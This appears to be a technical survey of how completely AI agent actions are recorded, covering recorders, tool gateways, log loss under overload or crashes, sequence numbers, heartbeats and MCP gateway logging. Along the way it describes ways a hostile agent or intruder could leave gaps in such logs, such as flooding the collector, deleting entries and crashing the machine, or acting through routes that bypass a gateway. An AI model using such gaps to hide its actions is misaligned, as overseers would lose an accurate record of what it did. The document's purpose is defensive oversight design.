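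Hempel and colleagues call this loss a semantic gap and regard monitoring at the tool interface as complementary to monitoring at the boundary. AgentBouncer narrows the gap by attaching the current tool call, and the agent's stated reason for it, to the events the judge considers. Such a link can be wrong. AgentSentinel judged some events against an out-of-date tool call, which caused 29 of its 36 false alarms in runs without an attack. In a log, the same mistake would attribute a real action to the wrong tool call. The action would still have an entry, but a reader would misidentify its cause.

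KAIROS can also hold an effect while the agent carries on, and later release or discard it. Its trace contains every proposed effect, including ones that never reached the outside world, and effects can be released in a different order from the one in which they were proposed. A reader therefore needs the release decisions as well as the trace to know what happened.

### Can the agent tamper with the recorder?

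In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the harness to an operating system's kernel and the model to an untrusted user. In all four agent platforms they examined (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw), the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input. An operating system would separate the two, so that an attacker who took over the input code could not simply change the access rules. A recorder that shares the harness's privileges has the same weakness.

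Joos and Pradel avoid this in their experiments by running the tools in a separate container from AgentBouncer. On a developer's own machine, the operator can add a rule that denies access to AgentBouncer's files, but has to remember to do so because the default list contains no denials. AgentBouncer also trusts the harness, which runs outside the container, so its record covers what the tools do but not what a compromised harness might do on its own.

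KAIROS puts the harness inside the virtual machine and the monitor outside, and allows for an agent that is hostile from the start. It therefore comes closer to an independent record, but its protection depends on the virtual machine because its threat model excludes escapes from the isolation layer.

### Is anything here small enough to verify?

Modern agent platforms seem unable to meet Anderson's standard. They combine a harness, plug-ins, third-party instructions and often a full operating system, and they change constantly. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw within about half a year of its release. A trustworthy record would be impossible if it required someone to verify the whole platform.

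The usual reply, which dates back to 1972, is that only the recorder and the isolation around it need to be trustworthy. Anderson argued that putting the security functions in one place made it unnecessary to certify the entire operating system. Hempel and colleagues apply the same reasoning, leaving the agent, its model and its tools outside the trusted computing base. The size and reliability of those parts do not affect whether their effects pass through the monitor.

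The trusted part can be smaller still if it only has to record actions. It can exclude the language models that judge actions in KAIROS and AgentBouncer, because they could be wrong every time without removing an entry. It can also exclude software that groups raw events into readable summaries, as long as the recorder saves the raw events first. A bug in that software might mislead a reader, but the original entries would still be there to check.

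The reply is right about the platform, but the part that must still be trusted is large. KAIROS depends on its host, virtual machine software, file-sharing layer and proxy. Hempel and colleagues assume that this part is small enough to validate, but they don't validate it. Verification has advanced a great deal since Anderson reported that no proof covered a program longer than a few hundred lines. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C met its specification. Building an agent recorder on a verified base therefore seems possible, but none of these three systems has such a base.

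A tool gateway presents the same dilemma as GCOS III. If the harness can run a shell command without going through the gateway, the gateway is not always invoked. Counting the harness as part of the recorder would nominally solve this, but the harness would then also have to be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

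## What happens to the record when the recorder is overloaded or fails?

An action can reach the recorder and still be missing from the log if its entry is lost before being written to disk. Linux Audit, the logging system that comes with Linux, illustrates where entries can be lost and what an administrator can do about it.

### From system call to disk

Suppose an agent runs a shell command that deletes a file. The command makes a system call asking the kernel to delete it. *Ellipsis* (2022), a paper on auditing in real-time systems, and Linux Audit's *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the system's control program, describe roughly this sequence:

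1. As the call begins, the kernel sets aside space for a record and fills in the details.
2. The kernel deletes the file.
3. As the call ends, the kernel checks it against the administrator's rules. If a rule matches, the kernel puts a record in a queue in memory and lets the command continue.
4. A background task in the kernel passes queued records to auditd, a program that runs outside the kernel.
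5. auditd writes the records to disk.

The file is gone before its record enters the queue, and the command doesn't wait for the record to be written to disk. This helps programs run quickly, but a crash can destroy records that are still in memory. The queue can also overflow if programs make system calls faster than auditd can store the records.

### When the queue is full

Grubb, in *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)*, warns that bursts of activity can overrun the default queue of 64 records. When the queue is full, the kernel waits for auditd to catch up, by default for up to 60 seconds. If that doesn't help, what happens next depends on a failure setting, which Grubb describes in *audit_set_failure(3)*:

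- **0 (silent):** the kernel skips the record and carries on.
- **1 (the default):** the kernel writes to the ordinary system log and carries on.
- **2 (panic):** the kernel halts the machine.

A recorder is fail-open if actions continue unrecorded when it fails, and fail-closed if they stop. The Linux audit manual suggests failure setting 2, which halts the machine, for secure environments, but this doesn't guarantee a complete log. The system call that overflowed the queue has normally taken effect by then, and the halt can destroy records still in memory. The setting also covers only the kernel. Grubb (2013) explains in *What constitutes -f failure?*, a mailing-list reply, that auditd has its own settings for errors such as a full disk, so a machine can be fail-closed in the kernel but fail-open in auditd.

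The kernel also counts the records it discards because of overflow. A count above zero shows that the log is incomplete, but not which actions are missing. A count of zero is weaker evidence that the log is complete, because the count excludes records lost in a crash and an administrator can reset it. Newer tools have similar counters. For example, *uringscope* (2026), which traces a fast input/output interface in Linux, reports dropped events.

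*eAudit*, by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, reports that Red Hat originally developed auditd for certification under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. In version 3.1 of the standard, requirement FAU_STG.4 covers preventing the loss of audit data when the stored log is full. The product may ignore new events, overwrite the oldest records, or block audited actions except those of an authorised user with special rights. Only the last option is fail-closed, and the exempt user's actions may still go unrecorded. A product can meet this requirement and still lose entries, so a certificate is not evidence of a complete log unless it also shows which option the product uses.

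### How much gets lost

*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which a script made system calls at an adjustable rate for 30 seconds. The researchers compared the number of events generated with the number each logging system processed. Sysdig, a widely used monitoring tool, lost about a third of the events on a single-core machine and almost 99% on a 32-core one. LTTng, a tracing tool, lost none on one core but between 60% and 72% on 32 cores. Linux Audit lost nearly all events once the script reached 1% of its top speed.

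Sysdig, LTTng and Linux Audit each pass every program's events through a single collector. Extra cores let programs generate events faster, but the collector can't use those cores to keep up. Even with the largest buffers that the 32-core physical machine could take without crashing, Sysdig lost 88% of events, LTTng 52% and Linux Audit 99%.

When programs share a collector, one busy program can also cause it to lose another's events. On a simulated web server, Jiang and colleagues put one application under heavy load and then made a connection through a different application. Each of the three systems missed every event from that connection in at least 107 of 120 trials. An agent running a demanding job could cause the collector to miss something else the agent did at the same time, whether or not the agent intended it.

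Sekar and colleagues got a very different result for auditd. In two single-threaded tests where they knew how many system calls to expect, auditd lost nothing, but one test took about five times as long as normal and the other about eight times. This may be because the kernel can make programs wait when the queue is full, until auditd catches up. The two studies used different loads and probably different settings, so neither figure is a general loss rate for auditd.

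Sekar and colleagues also built their own recorder, eAudit, which lost nothing in seven tests on up to 12 cores. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) ran the same seven tests with 16 threads on a 36-core virtual machine and found small losses. They compared eAudit with their own recorder, Nitro, and with QuickLog2, which adds tamper-evidence to auditd. They also made a version of eAudit that computes a cryptographic tag to reveal later changes.

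| Recorder | Building the Linux kernel | Simulated mail server | Constant reading and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 30.9% lost | 93.9% lost | 98.0% lost |
| eAudit | None lost | 1.9% lost | 4.9% lost |
| eAudit with tamper-evidence | 9.8% lost | 35.7% lost | 52.1% lost |
| Nitro | None lost | 0.4% lost | 2.2% lost |

Adding tamper-evidence to eAudit made its log much less complete, because the cryptography takes time while new events keep arriving. Nitro reduces the problem by giving each processor core its own key and tag, so cores don't have to wait for each other. An operator who adds signatures to an existing recorder should therefore measure again how many events it loses.

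The kernel build is probably the test most like a coding agent's work. It made about 27 million system calls of the kinds that eAudit logs, and both eAudit and Nitro recorded all of them. The harsher tests are less typical, but they matter for a claim that every action was recorded, because the agent's own commands help determine the load.

Logs of tool calls involve far fewer events but can lose entries too. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system that checks an agent's proposed actions and appends each decision and execution to a ledger file. When two writers used the file at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without an error, and with eight writers the loss rose to 31.32%. The tests also left 12 torn lines, which software reading the ledger may silently skip. Records were lost because the writers interfered with each other, which could easily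 happen when several agents share a log. Sending all entries through one writer would avoid this, but that writer would then need its own queue.

### Committing the entry before the effect

Overload and crashes leave gaps in the record only if an action can take effect without being logged. Keita and Homan (2026) give an ordering rule that prevents this in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. The paper is mostly about proving that published results came from a real computation, but one section applies the idea to agents.

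Someone first decides which actions need an entry, such as tool calls, file writes and messages. The log of these actions is complete by construction if none of them can take effect until the recorder has committed an entry for it. Telling the agent to log its own actions doesn't guarantee this, because a bug or a compromised operator could skip the entry.

Keita and Homan's tool, K-Veritas, applies the rule through a hook where each agent calls its tools. The guarantee covers only designated actions that pass through the hook. Keita and Homan also acknowledge that software-only protection can't withstand an attacker who controls the operating system.

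Their definition requires an entry to include an action's outputs as well as its inputs, but the outputs don't exist until the action has run. A recorder that commits first therefore has to add the result later. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) describes an audit component for agents that can write separate entries before an action, after it and when it fails. Combined with the ordering rule, this gives four steps:

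1. The recorder writes an intent entry with an identifier, the agent, the tool and the arguments.
2. It forces the entry onto disk or waits for another machine to confirm that it has stored a copy. An ordinary file write isn't enough, because the data may still be in memory.
3. It releases the action.
4. It writes an outcome entry with the same identifier and makes that durable too.

A crash leaves different evidence depending on when it happens:

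| Time of the crash | What the log contains | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intent entry is durable | Nothing, or a damaged entry | Nothing |
| After the intent entry is durable, before the action starts | Intent only | Nothing |
| After the action starts, before the outcome entry is durable | Intent only | Part or all of the action |
| After the outcome entry is durable | Intent and outcome | The action, with a known result |

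An intent entry without an outcome therefore doesn't show whether the action happened. If the action was sending an email, only the mail server's records can show whether the agent sent it. If the recorder repeats the action after a restart, the email could go out twice, unless the server recognises the identifier and ignores the duplicate. If the recorder doesn't repeat it, the email may never go out.

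The rule therefore protects the record's completeness, but some of the actions it lists may never have happened. A reader should count an intent with no matching result as "outcome unknown" until another record shows what happened.

Logging after the action has the opposite weakness, because a crash can leave an effect with no log entry. Sekar and colleagues estimated how many records a sudden stop could destroy by killing a test program at a random moment and counting the records that the logger wrote afterwards. Linux Audit, Sysdig and CamFlow, a research recorder, each had tens or hundreds of thousands of records still in memory. eAudit, measured with a more precise method, had an average of about 400 records in memory on one core and 1,000 on twelve.

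A crash can also weaken K-Veritas's protection against tampering. Its server signs the last hash in the chain only when the session closes. If the session crashes first, someone could delete entries from the end of the chain without invalidating a signature. The missing closing signature would still show that the session had not ended normally.

### What waiting for the recorder costs

A recorder can avoid losing events to overload by making programs wait when its buffer is full. Jiang and colleagues modified Sysdig to do this. The modified version lost no events, but a busy application could slow down another through the shared collector. In the worst case, the second application lost 83.7% of its performance, even though the operating system limited how much processor time each could use.

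Their own recorder, NoDrop, gives each thread of a program a separate buffer. When the buffer is full, the thread has to process its own records before it can continue, so a busy program mostly slows itself down. NoDrop lost no events in any test and added an average overhead of 6.58% to applications. But it cuts off large values after 80 bytes, so an event's entry can lack content a reader needs.

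eAudit's buffered design slowed programs by a similar amount, lengthening running times by an average of 5.8% in the four tests that weren't designed to push system calls to the limit. These figures come from different machines and tests, but they suggest that a recorder can avoid loss under heavy load without slowing programs much more than buffering does.

NoDrop records a system call after the kernel has carried it out, so a crash can still leave an effect without an entry. The stricter rule of committing each entry before its effect adds a durable write to every designated action, so the total delay depends on how many actions there are. If each write takes one millisecond, the writes add 0.2 seconds in total to 200 tool calls. They would add 7.5 hours to the 27 million system calls in the kernel build if those calls ran one after another.

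Committing a log entry before the action runs is therefore practical for tool calls but much harder for system calls. A record of tool calls misses most of what a shell command does, so an operator could commit an entry before each tool call and use a buffered system-call recorder for the details. The log would then be complete by construction for tool calls that go through the hook, but its completeness for file changes would still depend on the buffer.

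### Stop the agent or lose the entry?

Commit-before-effect is fail-closed, because an action can't proceed if the recorder can't commit its entry. A recorder that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During that time, a fail-closed agent can't take designated actions, whereas a fail-open agent can take them without leaving a record.

Outages block an action more often when it depends on several components. In Tallam's proposed architecture, an action proceeds only if every applicable infrastructure layer confirms that it has carried out its part of the decision. If an action needs four layers, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, all four are available only 99.6% of the time. The agent can't take that action for almost three hours a month. Tallam's policy decisions take only a few microseconds, so outages may well delay agents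 more than the checks do.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a test of whether a fail-closed tool gateway records every call that reaches a tool. Racioppi would restart the gateway and take down the service that approves actions while agents are making calls, then check that each call that reached a tool has an entry. The target is 100%, and any missing entry counts as a defect. A second target is that, for 95% of automatically approved calls, the added delay is no more than 5% of the median time a tool takes to run. The system is still being built, and Racioppi reports no results.

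An attacker who can overload the recorder can create a gap in the log if it is fail-open, or stop the agent from working if it is fail-closed. For an agent that sends payments, an interruption is probably better than an unrecorded transfer, but stopping an agent that keeps a hospital system running could do more harm than a gap in the log.

An operator can make this choice separately for each type of action. eAudit already passes records of privilege changes to the logging program immediately, but can hold records of reads and writes for up to about 16 milliseconds. An agent's recorder could similarly require a durable entry before a payment or an external email, but let file reads continue during an outage. The operator could then claim a complete record of payments and external emails, but not of file reads.

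## How do sequence numbers, heartbeats and counts reveal missing entries?

If a recorder numbers its entries in order, a reader who finds entry 41 followed by entry 43 can tell that entry 42 is missing. Network engineers have long counted lost packets this way. The method also works for an agent's log if the recorder assigns each number before the entry can be lost.

### Counting what is missing

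The usual formula comes from internet audio and video. Schulzrinne (2003), in *RTP*, the specification of a protocol for live media, calculates losses from the first and highest sequence numbers that the receiver has seen. For a log, the formula is:

**missing entries = last number − first number + 1 − entries received**

Suppose a tool gateway numbers its entries from 1 and sends them to a collector, a separate machine that stores them. The first entry to arrive is number 1 and the last is number 500, but the collector has only 493 entries, so 7 are missing. The collector can list the missing numbers, and the entries on either side show roughly when each gap occurred.

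The gateway then sends a closing total of 512, which shows that another 12 entries are missing from the end. That brings the loss to 19 of 512 entries, or 3.7%. Without the total, the collector would have calculated a loss of 1.4%.

Duplicates can hide losses. RTP counts every packet that arrives, including second copies. If five of the collector's 493 entries were duplicates, only 488 would be distinct, and 12 of the first 500 would be missing instead of 7. This hardly matters in a phone call, but a log check should count distinct sequence numbers.

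Losses at the start can go unnoticed too. Under RTP, a sender should start from a random number, so the receiver has to treat the first number it receives as the beginning. If a log always starts at 1, a reader can tell when the first entries are missing.

### Who assigns the number, and when?

Each channel, meaning a stream of entries from one recorder to one reader, needs its own counter. The standard *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) adds signatures and numbering to syslog, a common format for sending log messages between machines. An administrator might send some messages to one collector and the rest to another. If all the messages shared one counter, neither collector could distinguish a lost message from one meant for the other. The standard therefore lets the sender number each group separately.

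It also matters when the gateway assigns sequence numbers. Suppose a gateway has recorded entry 41 and its buffer is full when a new tool call arrives. If it assigns number 42 on arrival and then drops the entry, the next entry is 43 and the reader sees a gap. If it assigns numbers only when it writes entries, the next entry is 42 and there is no gap.

IPFIX is a standard for sending summaries of network traffic from routers and similar devices to a collector. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, 2013) says that if a device discards records because its queue is full, its sequence numbers must reflect the loss. This rule applies to the one transport protocol that every IPFIX product must support.

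### Restarts, reordering and wraparound

Entries can arrive late, a recorder can restart, and a counter of fixed size eventually returns to zero. RTP's counter has only 65,536 values, which last about 22 minutes at 50 packets per second. Its sample code compares each new number with the highest so far:

1. If the new number is less than 3,000 ahead, the receiver accepts it and treats any skipped numbers as missing for now. If the counter has passed its maximum on the way, the receiver adds 65,536 to its running total, so the wraparound doesn't look like a huge gap.
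2. If the number is up to about 100 behind, the receiver treats the packet as late or as a duplicate.
3. If the number is anywhere else, the receiver rejects the packet. But if the next packet continues from that number, the receiver assumes that the sender has restarted and begins a new count.

The limits of 3,000 and 100 allow for a one-minute break and a two-second delay at 50 packets per second.

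Starting a new count is reasonable for a phone call, but in an audit log it erases the losses recorded so far. Signed syslog instead gives each restart a higher session number and begins the message numbers again at 1, so message 1 of session 8 can't be confused with message 1 of session 7. If session numbers rise by one each time, a reader can also notice that a whole session is missing. The standard also allows the clock time as a session number, but then a reader can't tell from the numbers that a session is missing. A device that can't store its last session number across restarts has to use 0 every time, so its messages before and after a restart are hard to tell apart.

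### Why the end of a log needs a heartbeat

A gap in sequence numbers is visible only once a later entry arrives. If the last 12 of 512 entries disappear, the log ends at entry 500, just as it would if the agent had finished there. A closing count of entries reveals the loss when a session ends normally.

Heartbeats can reveal missing entries in sessions that are still running or that end in a crash. The recorder sends these short messages at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened, and each gives the latest sequence number assigned. If the collector has entries up to 500 and a heartbeat gives the number 512, 12 entries are late or lost. If the heartbeats stop, either the recorder or the connection has failed. Heartbeats therefore distinguish an idle agent from a broken recorder, which an empty log can't do. RTP senders similarly report how many packets they have sent, normally at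 average intervals of at least five seconds.

As with outside checkpoints, the interval between checks determines how many entries can disappear unnoticed. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) describes a log for agents that work in a loop, with a checkpoint of the log's length once per iteration.

A session may lack a closing total because of an ordinary crash, but an intruder could also delete the last entries and then crash the machine to make the loss look accidental. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) reports that Blass and Noubir first formalised crash attacks and showed that every secure logging system of the time was vulnerable to them. A heartbeat stored on another machine limits what such an attack can hide, because it still shows how far the counter had reached.

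### How network flow export does it

An IPFIX message can contain several records, and its sequence number is the number of records sent before it. If a message numbered 1,000 contains 20 records, the next message should be numbered 1,020. If it is numbered 1,045 instead, the collector has missed 25 records.

The jump doesn't show why the records are missing. Claise lists an overloaded device, a restart, network congestion and an overloaded collector among the possible causes of out-of-sequence numbers. Reordering, duplicates and false messages from an attacker can also disturb the numbers.

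The standard also defines optional reports in which the device gives its own totals. Together with the sequence numbers, they cover losses at different stages:

| What went wrong | What shows it |
|---|---|
| The device ignored a packet and never counted it in any record | A total of ignored packets, with the times of the first and last |
| The device made a record but didn't send it | A total of unsent records, with the times of the first and last |
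| A record disappeared on its way to the collector | A jump in the sequence numbers |
| The final records disappeared | The device's total of exported records |

The first row matters most for completeness because an ignored packet never became a record, so it can't leave a gap in the record numbers. But the total doesn't show what was lost, and neither does Linux Audit's count of discarded records.

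Sequence numbers can also produce false alarms. According to an entry in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, a list of reported errors in internet standards, one IPFIX definition doesn't make clear whether the count includes the current message. A device and a collector that implement it differently would disagree about every message, even if nothing was lost. *ipfix sequence error problem* (Sharma, 2014) describes a similar failure. The collector logged sequence errors, which suggested missing flows, but a user found that the exporting program was writing the wrong number.

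### How signed syslog does it

In signed syslog, the messages themselves don't carry the numbers. The sender follows them with a signed block that lists the hashes of up to 99 messages and gives the number of the first. To check a stored log, a reader does the following:

1. Verify the signature on each block.
2. Work out each message's number from its position in the block.
3. Look for a stored message with the same hash.
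4. Write the messages found to a new file, with their numbers. Any number without a message is a gap.

The block still contains the missing message's hash, so if a copy is found on another machine, the reader can confirm that it matches the original. The blocks are numbered separately, so the reader can detect a lost block when the next one arrives.

The sender signs messages in batches, waiting up to a time limit that the operator sets. Kelsey and colleagues suggest 30 seconds or five minutes, depending on how soon readers need to verify messages. If the machine crashes during the wait, messages that never reached the collector have no number recorded anywhere else, so their loss leaves no gap in the sequence.

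### When the receiver keeps a log too

Both standards depend on the sender to number its messages honestly. A sender that wants to hide a message can leave it out before numbering the rest. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, deal with this by making the receiver keep a log as well. Their system is for networks whose computers belong to different owners. When computer A sends a message to computer B:

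1. A logs the message and sends it with a signed commitment to A's log up to that entry.
2. B checks the signature, logs the message and returns an acknowledgement with a signed commitment to B's own log.
3. A checks the acknowledgement and keeps it.

If A later removes the message from its log, the log no longer matches the commitment that B holds. Other computers act as witnesses. They collect these commitments and periodically check that the log's entries form a single hash chain that matches all the commitments.

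If B doesn't acknowledge a message, A asks B's witnesses to pass it on, and they mark B as suspected until B answers. Silence doesn't prove misconduct, because a slow network can also cause it.

PeerReview's sequence numbers must increase but may skip values, and they can be timestamps. A gap therefore doesn't show that an entry is missing. Evidence of a missing message comes only from the other party's commitment.

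This works only if at least one of the two parties is honest, because two dishonest parties can exchange a message and both leave it out of their logs. An agent's email to an independent mail server could be covered, but a message between two agents with the same compromised harness might not be. Deleting a local file isn't covered, since it involves no second party.

Haeberlen and colleagues applied PeerReview to a network file system, peer-to-peer email and a system for distributing data to many computers. If witnesses must be guaranteed to detect every detectable fault, the number of extra messages grows with the square of the network's size, which limited PeerReview to a few hundred computers. PeerReview also checks behaviour by replaying each log on a reference copy of the software, which requires the same inputs to always give the same outputs. Language-model agents often give different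 outputs for the same inputs, but the exchange of commitments doesn't depend on the replay.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a related scheme in which the service that receives an agent's request issues a signed receipt. The agent's owner can later ask a log for all the receipts. If the log's operator returns only 10 of 20, those 10 pass their checks and the owner can't tell that the rest are missing. The paper proposes sending each receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding it would require all of their operators to collude. *Notarized Agents* acknowledges that this doesn't prove cryptographically that the set is complete.

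### Numbering an agent's channels

*HANSARD* applies channel numbering to groups of AI agents. It places recorders on model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task delegation. The recorders are not agents, and they keep their signing keys in secure hardware. Each one numbers the entries on its channel, links them in a hash chain and continuously publishes fingerprints of its log to an append-only public log. When an entry arrives with a number missing before it, the system raises an alarm and may hold a pending action until a person approves it.

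The alarm needs a later entry, so without a heartbeat or a closing total it can't detect entries missing from the end of a channel. It also can't detect an action that the recorder skips without using up a number. *HANSARD* considers recorders that collude with the agents, and concedes that a design within one organisation can't defeat them. It relies on recorders in other organisations to produce records that conflict with the false record.

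The guarantee covers only channels that pass through a recorder. An effect that takes another route leaves no gap in the record, so *HANSARD* requires the operator to list the recorded channels, and the known unrecorded ones, before the agents start work. The operator signs and publishes the list. An investigator can then tell a missing record from one that nobody planned to keep. *HANSARD* is a proposed architecture that nobody has yet built or tested, and it leaves open whether recording at all five points is practical in a busy system.

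Counts can also reveal gaps in the record of a single action. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) calculates the fraction of expected stages that have a receipt. If a tool call should leave receipts for the request, the approval, the execution and the result, and the execution receipt is missing, the score is 3 out of 4. Blocked and abandoned actions get a closing record, so they don't look like lost executions. But an action that left no receipts may never be included in the calculation.

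### Events that never got a number

Events can fail to reach the stream that a collector checks, as happened during an outage in OpenAI's audit log. The log covers administrative changes on the company's API platform, such as creating an access key or adding a user. According to OpenAI (2026), engineers split a large service into smaller ones in November 2025 and failed to set a configuration value that one of the new services needed to publish its audit events. That service kept making changes for customers, but the events for those changes never entered the log.

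OpenAI did not notice the problem for roughly three months. A second, unrelated fault had disrupted its monitoring of audit-log publishing, and it had no alert for a drop in the number of events. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026 after customers reported the problem, and deployed a fix a little over two hours later.

The fault affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of access keys, service accounts, projects and users. OpenAI asked Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for a detailed history of database changes, but none was available. OpenAI's own records of changes were incomplete too. On 22 February it began rebuilding entries from other data, with two permanent losses:

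- The rebuilt entries don't show who made the change, or details such as the network address it came from.
- For six types of update, OpenAI could recover only the latest change to each item. If someone had changed a user's permissions and then changed them back, the first change would be missing.

An intruder, or an agent with administrative access, could have created a key during this period and deleted it later, and the log might never show who did so.

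Sequence numbers alone would probably not have exposed the fault. If the log had numbered events on arrival, the numbers would have had no gap, because the missing events never arrived. If the new service had numbered its own events, the collector would still have needed a later event from that service to detect a gap. A heartbeat with a running total could have worked, but only if the service counted changes as it made them and sent the total by a route that didn't depend on the missing setting.

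OpenAI has since added alerts for unexpected drops in each type of event. These alerts don't need sequence numbers, because they compare current volume with usual volume. The old service had published these events before the migration, so such an alert would probably have caught the fault quickly for common events.

Missing entries are harder to detect from counts when the events are rare. If a platform normally logs 200 new keys a day, a day with none almost certainly indicates a fault. But if a type of event occurs at random once a week on average, a given three-week period will have none about 5% of the time. Small losses are hard to notice even for common events, since a daily count that averages 200 typically varies by about 14 in either direction. An alert on volume can therefore reveal that a recorder has stopped, but it is unlikely to reveal that someone has suppressed a single entry.

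A newly deployed agent has no usual log volume to compare against. Its operator could instead schedule a harmless test action, such as creating and deleting a dummy key every hour, and raise an alarm if the matching entries don't appear. This would also work for rare types of event, as long as the test entries reach the log by the same route as the real ones.

OpenAI also modified its databases to record who made each change, as a second source for recovery. It advised affected customers to consider using their own identity and change-management records when investigating that period.

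## What do tool gateways in deployed agent platforms record?

Many tool gateways handle calls that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 so that agents and tools from different makers could work together. Its main libraries are downloaded almost half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of its latest version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway that handles MCP traffic can read the name and arguments of every call that reaches it, but platforms differ in how much of this they record.

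### How MCP carries a tool call

MCP connects a client, which is part of the harness, to servers, which are programs that offer tools. To run a tool, the client sends a server a short structured message. In earlier versions, a client using a remote server normally opened a session and put the session's identifier in every later message, so a gateway could group an agent's calls by session. In the version of 28 July 2026, each message is self-contained, so a gateway needs some other identifier to group the calls.

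Remote servers receive these messages over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), an agent asks for the weather in Seattle. The message's headers give the method, `tools/call`, and the tool's name, `get_weather`. The body repeats both and adds the location. A gateway can check and log the headers without reading the body, but the log then doesn't show which city the agent asked about.

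The tool's name appears in both the header and the body, so the two copies could disagree. If the header named a harmless tool and the body a dangerous one, a gateway that read only headers would approve and log the wrong tool. The specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to reject requests in which the two names differ. Older versions of MCP lack this rule, so the specification advises gateways that base decisions on these headers to refuse requests that use an older version or don't state one.

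A client starts a local server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026). These messages have no headers and don't cross a network, so a gateway on another machine never receives them.

A local server can write log messages to a third channel, standard error, but the client may ignore them. In its post on the release candidate, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project deprecated MCP's logging feature and recommended that local servers use standard error instead. Unless a local server also writes its log to a file, the log survives only if the harness saves it.

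MCP doesn't require anyone to keep an audit log. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires servers to check tool inputs, but only recommends that clients log tool use for audit. Following that recommendation would only produce another log written by the harness.

### One call through a gateway

Suppose a customer-service agent tries to refund $2,000 using a payment tool on a remote server, and the company's policy allows refunds only up to $1,000. A typical gateway would handle the call as follows:

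1. **Authentication.** The gateway checks the access token sent with the request, which identifies the user or agent making the call.
2. **Policy check.** It decides whether that caller may use this tool. To apply the $1,000 limit, it also has to read the amount in the body.
3. **Forwarding.** If the policy allows the call, the gateway sends it to the payment server.
4. **Result.** The server replies with a result or an error, which the gateway passes back to the harness.
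5. **Log entry.** The gateway records the call. Some gateways also write an entry when they start processing it.

This invented entry shows what a detailed record could contain:

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:12:07 | When the request reached the gateway |
| Sequence number | 8841 | Whether neighbouring entries are missing |
| Caller | `refund-agent`, acting for `m.ortiz` | Whose permission the agent used |
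| Server and tool | `payments`, `issue_refund` | What kind of action the agent requested |
| Arguments | Order 5531, $2,000 | Exactly what it requested |
| Policy decision | Deny | Whether the call broke the policy |
| Policy mode | Log only | Whether the gateway enforced the decision |
| Result | Success, after 412 milliseconds | What the payment server reported |

If the caller field comes from the client name in an MCP request, it may be false, because the client can give any name. A verified token is better evidence, although it may identify only a shared service account. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the user, the organisation running the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tool itself. They argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, which requires a record of who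 delegated what to whom.

Gateways can evaluate a policy without enforcing it, so the policy mode affects how a logged decision should be read. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* tests this on Amazon's agent platform. The policy prohibited a $2,000 refund, but in log-only mode the call went through and the tool reported success. An investigator who saw the policy decision without the mode would think the gateway had stopped the refund.

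Even when nothing goes wrong, entries and actions may not match one to one:

- If a tool needs the user's confirmation, the server asks for it and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. One refund then produces two tool-call requests.
- An MCP extension for long tasks lets a server answer a call with a task identifier, and the client asks for the outcome later. The entry for the original call then doesn't show whether the task succeeded.
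- A client can cancel a call to a remote server by closing the connection. The server may already have carried out the action, but it can't send any more messages about it, so the entry has no result.
- When a tool runs but fails, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error. A gateway that logs only the HTTP status could record this as a success.

An auditor who counts requests could therefore overestimate the number of actions, and one who counts successful statuses could include failures.

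### What the platforms document

Google's Agent Gateway sits between agents and the tools or other agents they call. Its request log covers decisions to allow or deny traffic. Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* lists the log's fields, including the time, details of the HTTP request, the MCP method, the tool's name, the server that matched the request and the authorisation service that handled it. It does not list tool arguments or results.

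The gateway can also produce traces, which follow a request through several services and can help an engineer find a slow one. Google recommends tracing only 1% or 0.1% of requests in busy systems. At the lower rate, 100,000 tool calls would yield about 100 traces, so traces can't show that every call has an entry.

Google also runs MCP servers that give agents access to its cloud products, such as the BigQuery database, and these servers have a separate audit log. Google Cloud leaves the log's Data Access entries off by default because they can take up a lot of space, and customers who turn them on may have to pay for the extra volume. These entries cover methods that require permission to read or write data, so while they are off, an agent could change data through one of these servers without leaving an entry in the log.

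A customer can record tool-call arguments with Model Armor, Google's service for screening prompts and tool traffic. Google Cloud's *Configure logging* describes an optional log for Google's own MCP servers that includes tool calls, tool responses and the screening results.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a gateway as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS (2025) announced logging of individual gateway calls in September 2025, and customers can send the entries to any of three Amazon services. The AgentCore log entry in Classmethod's test contains the note "Started processing request" and the request body, where MCP puts a tool's arguments. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data*, customers can monitor the gateway even if they run their agents elsewhere. The gateway could therefore provide evidence about a harness that AWS doesn't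 control.

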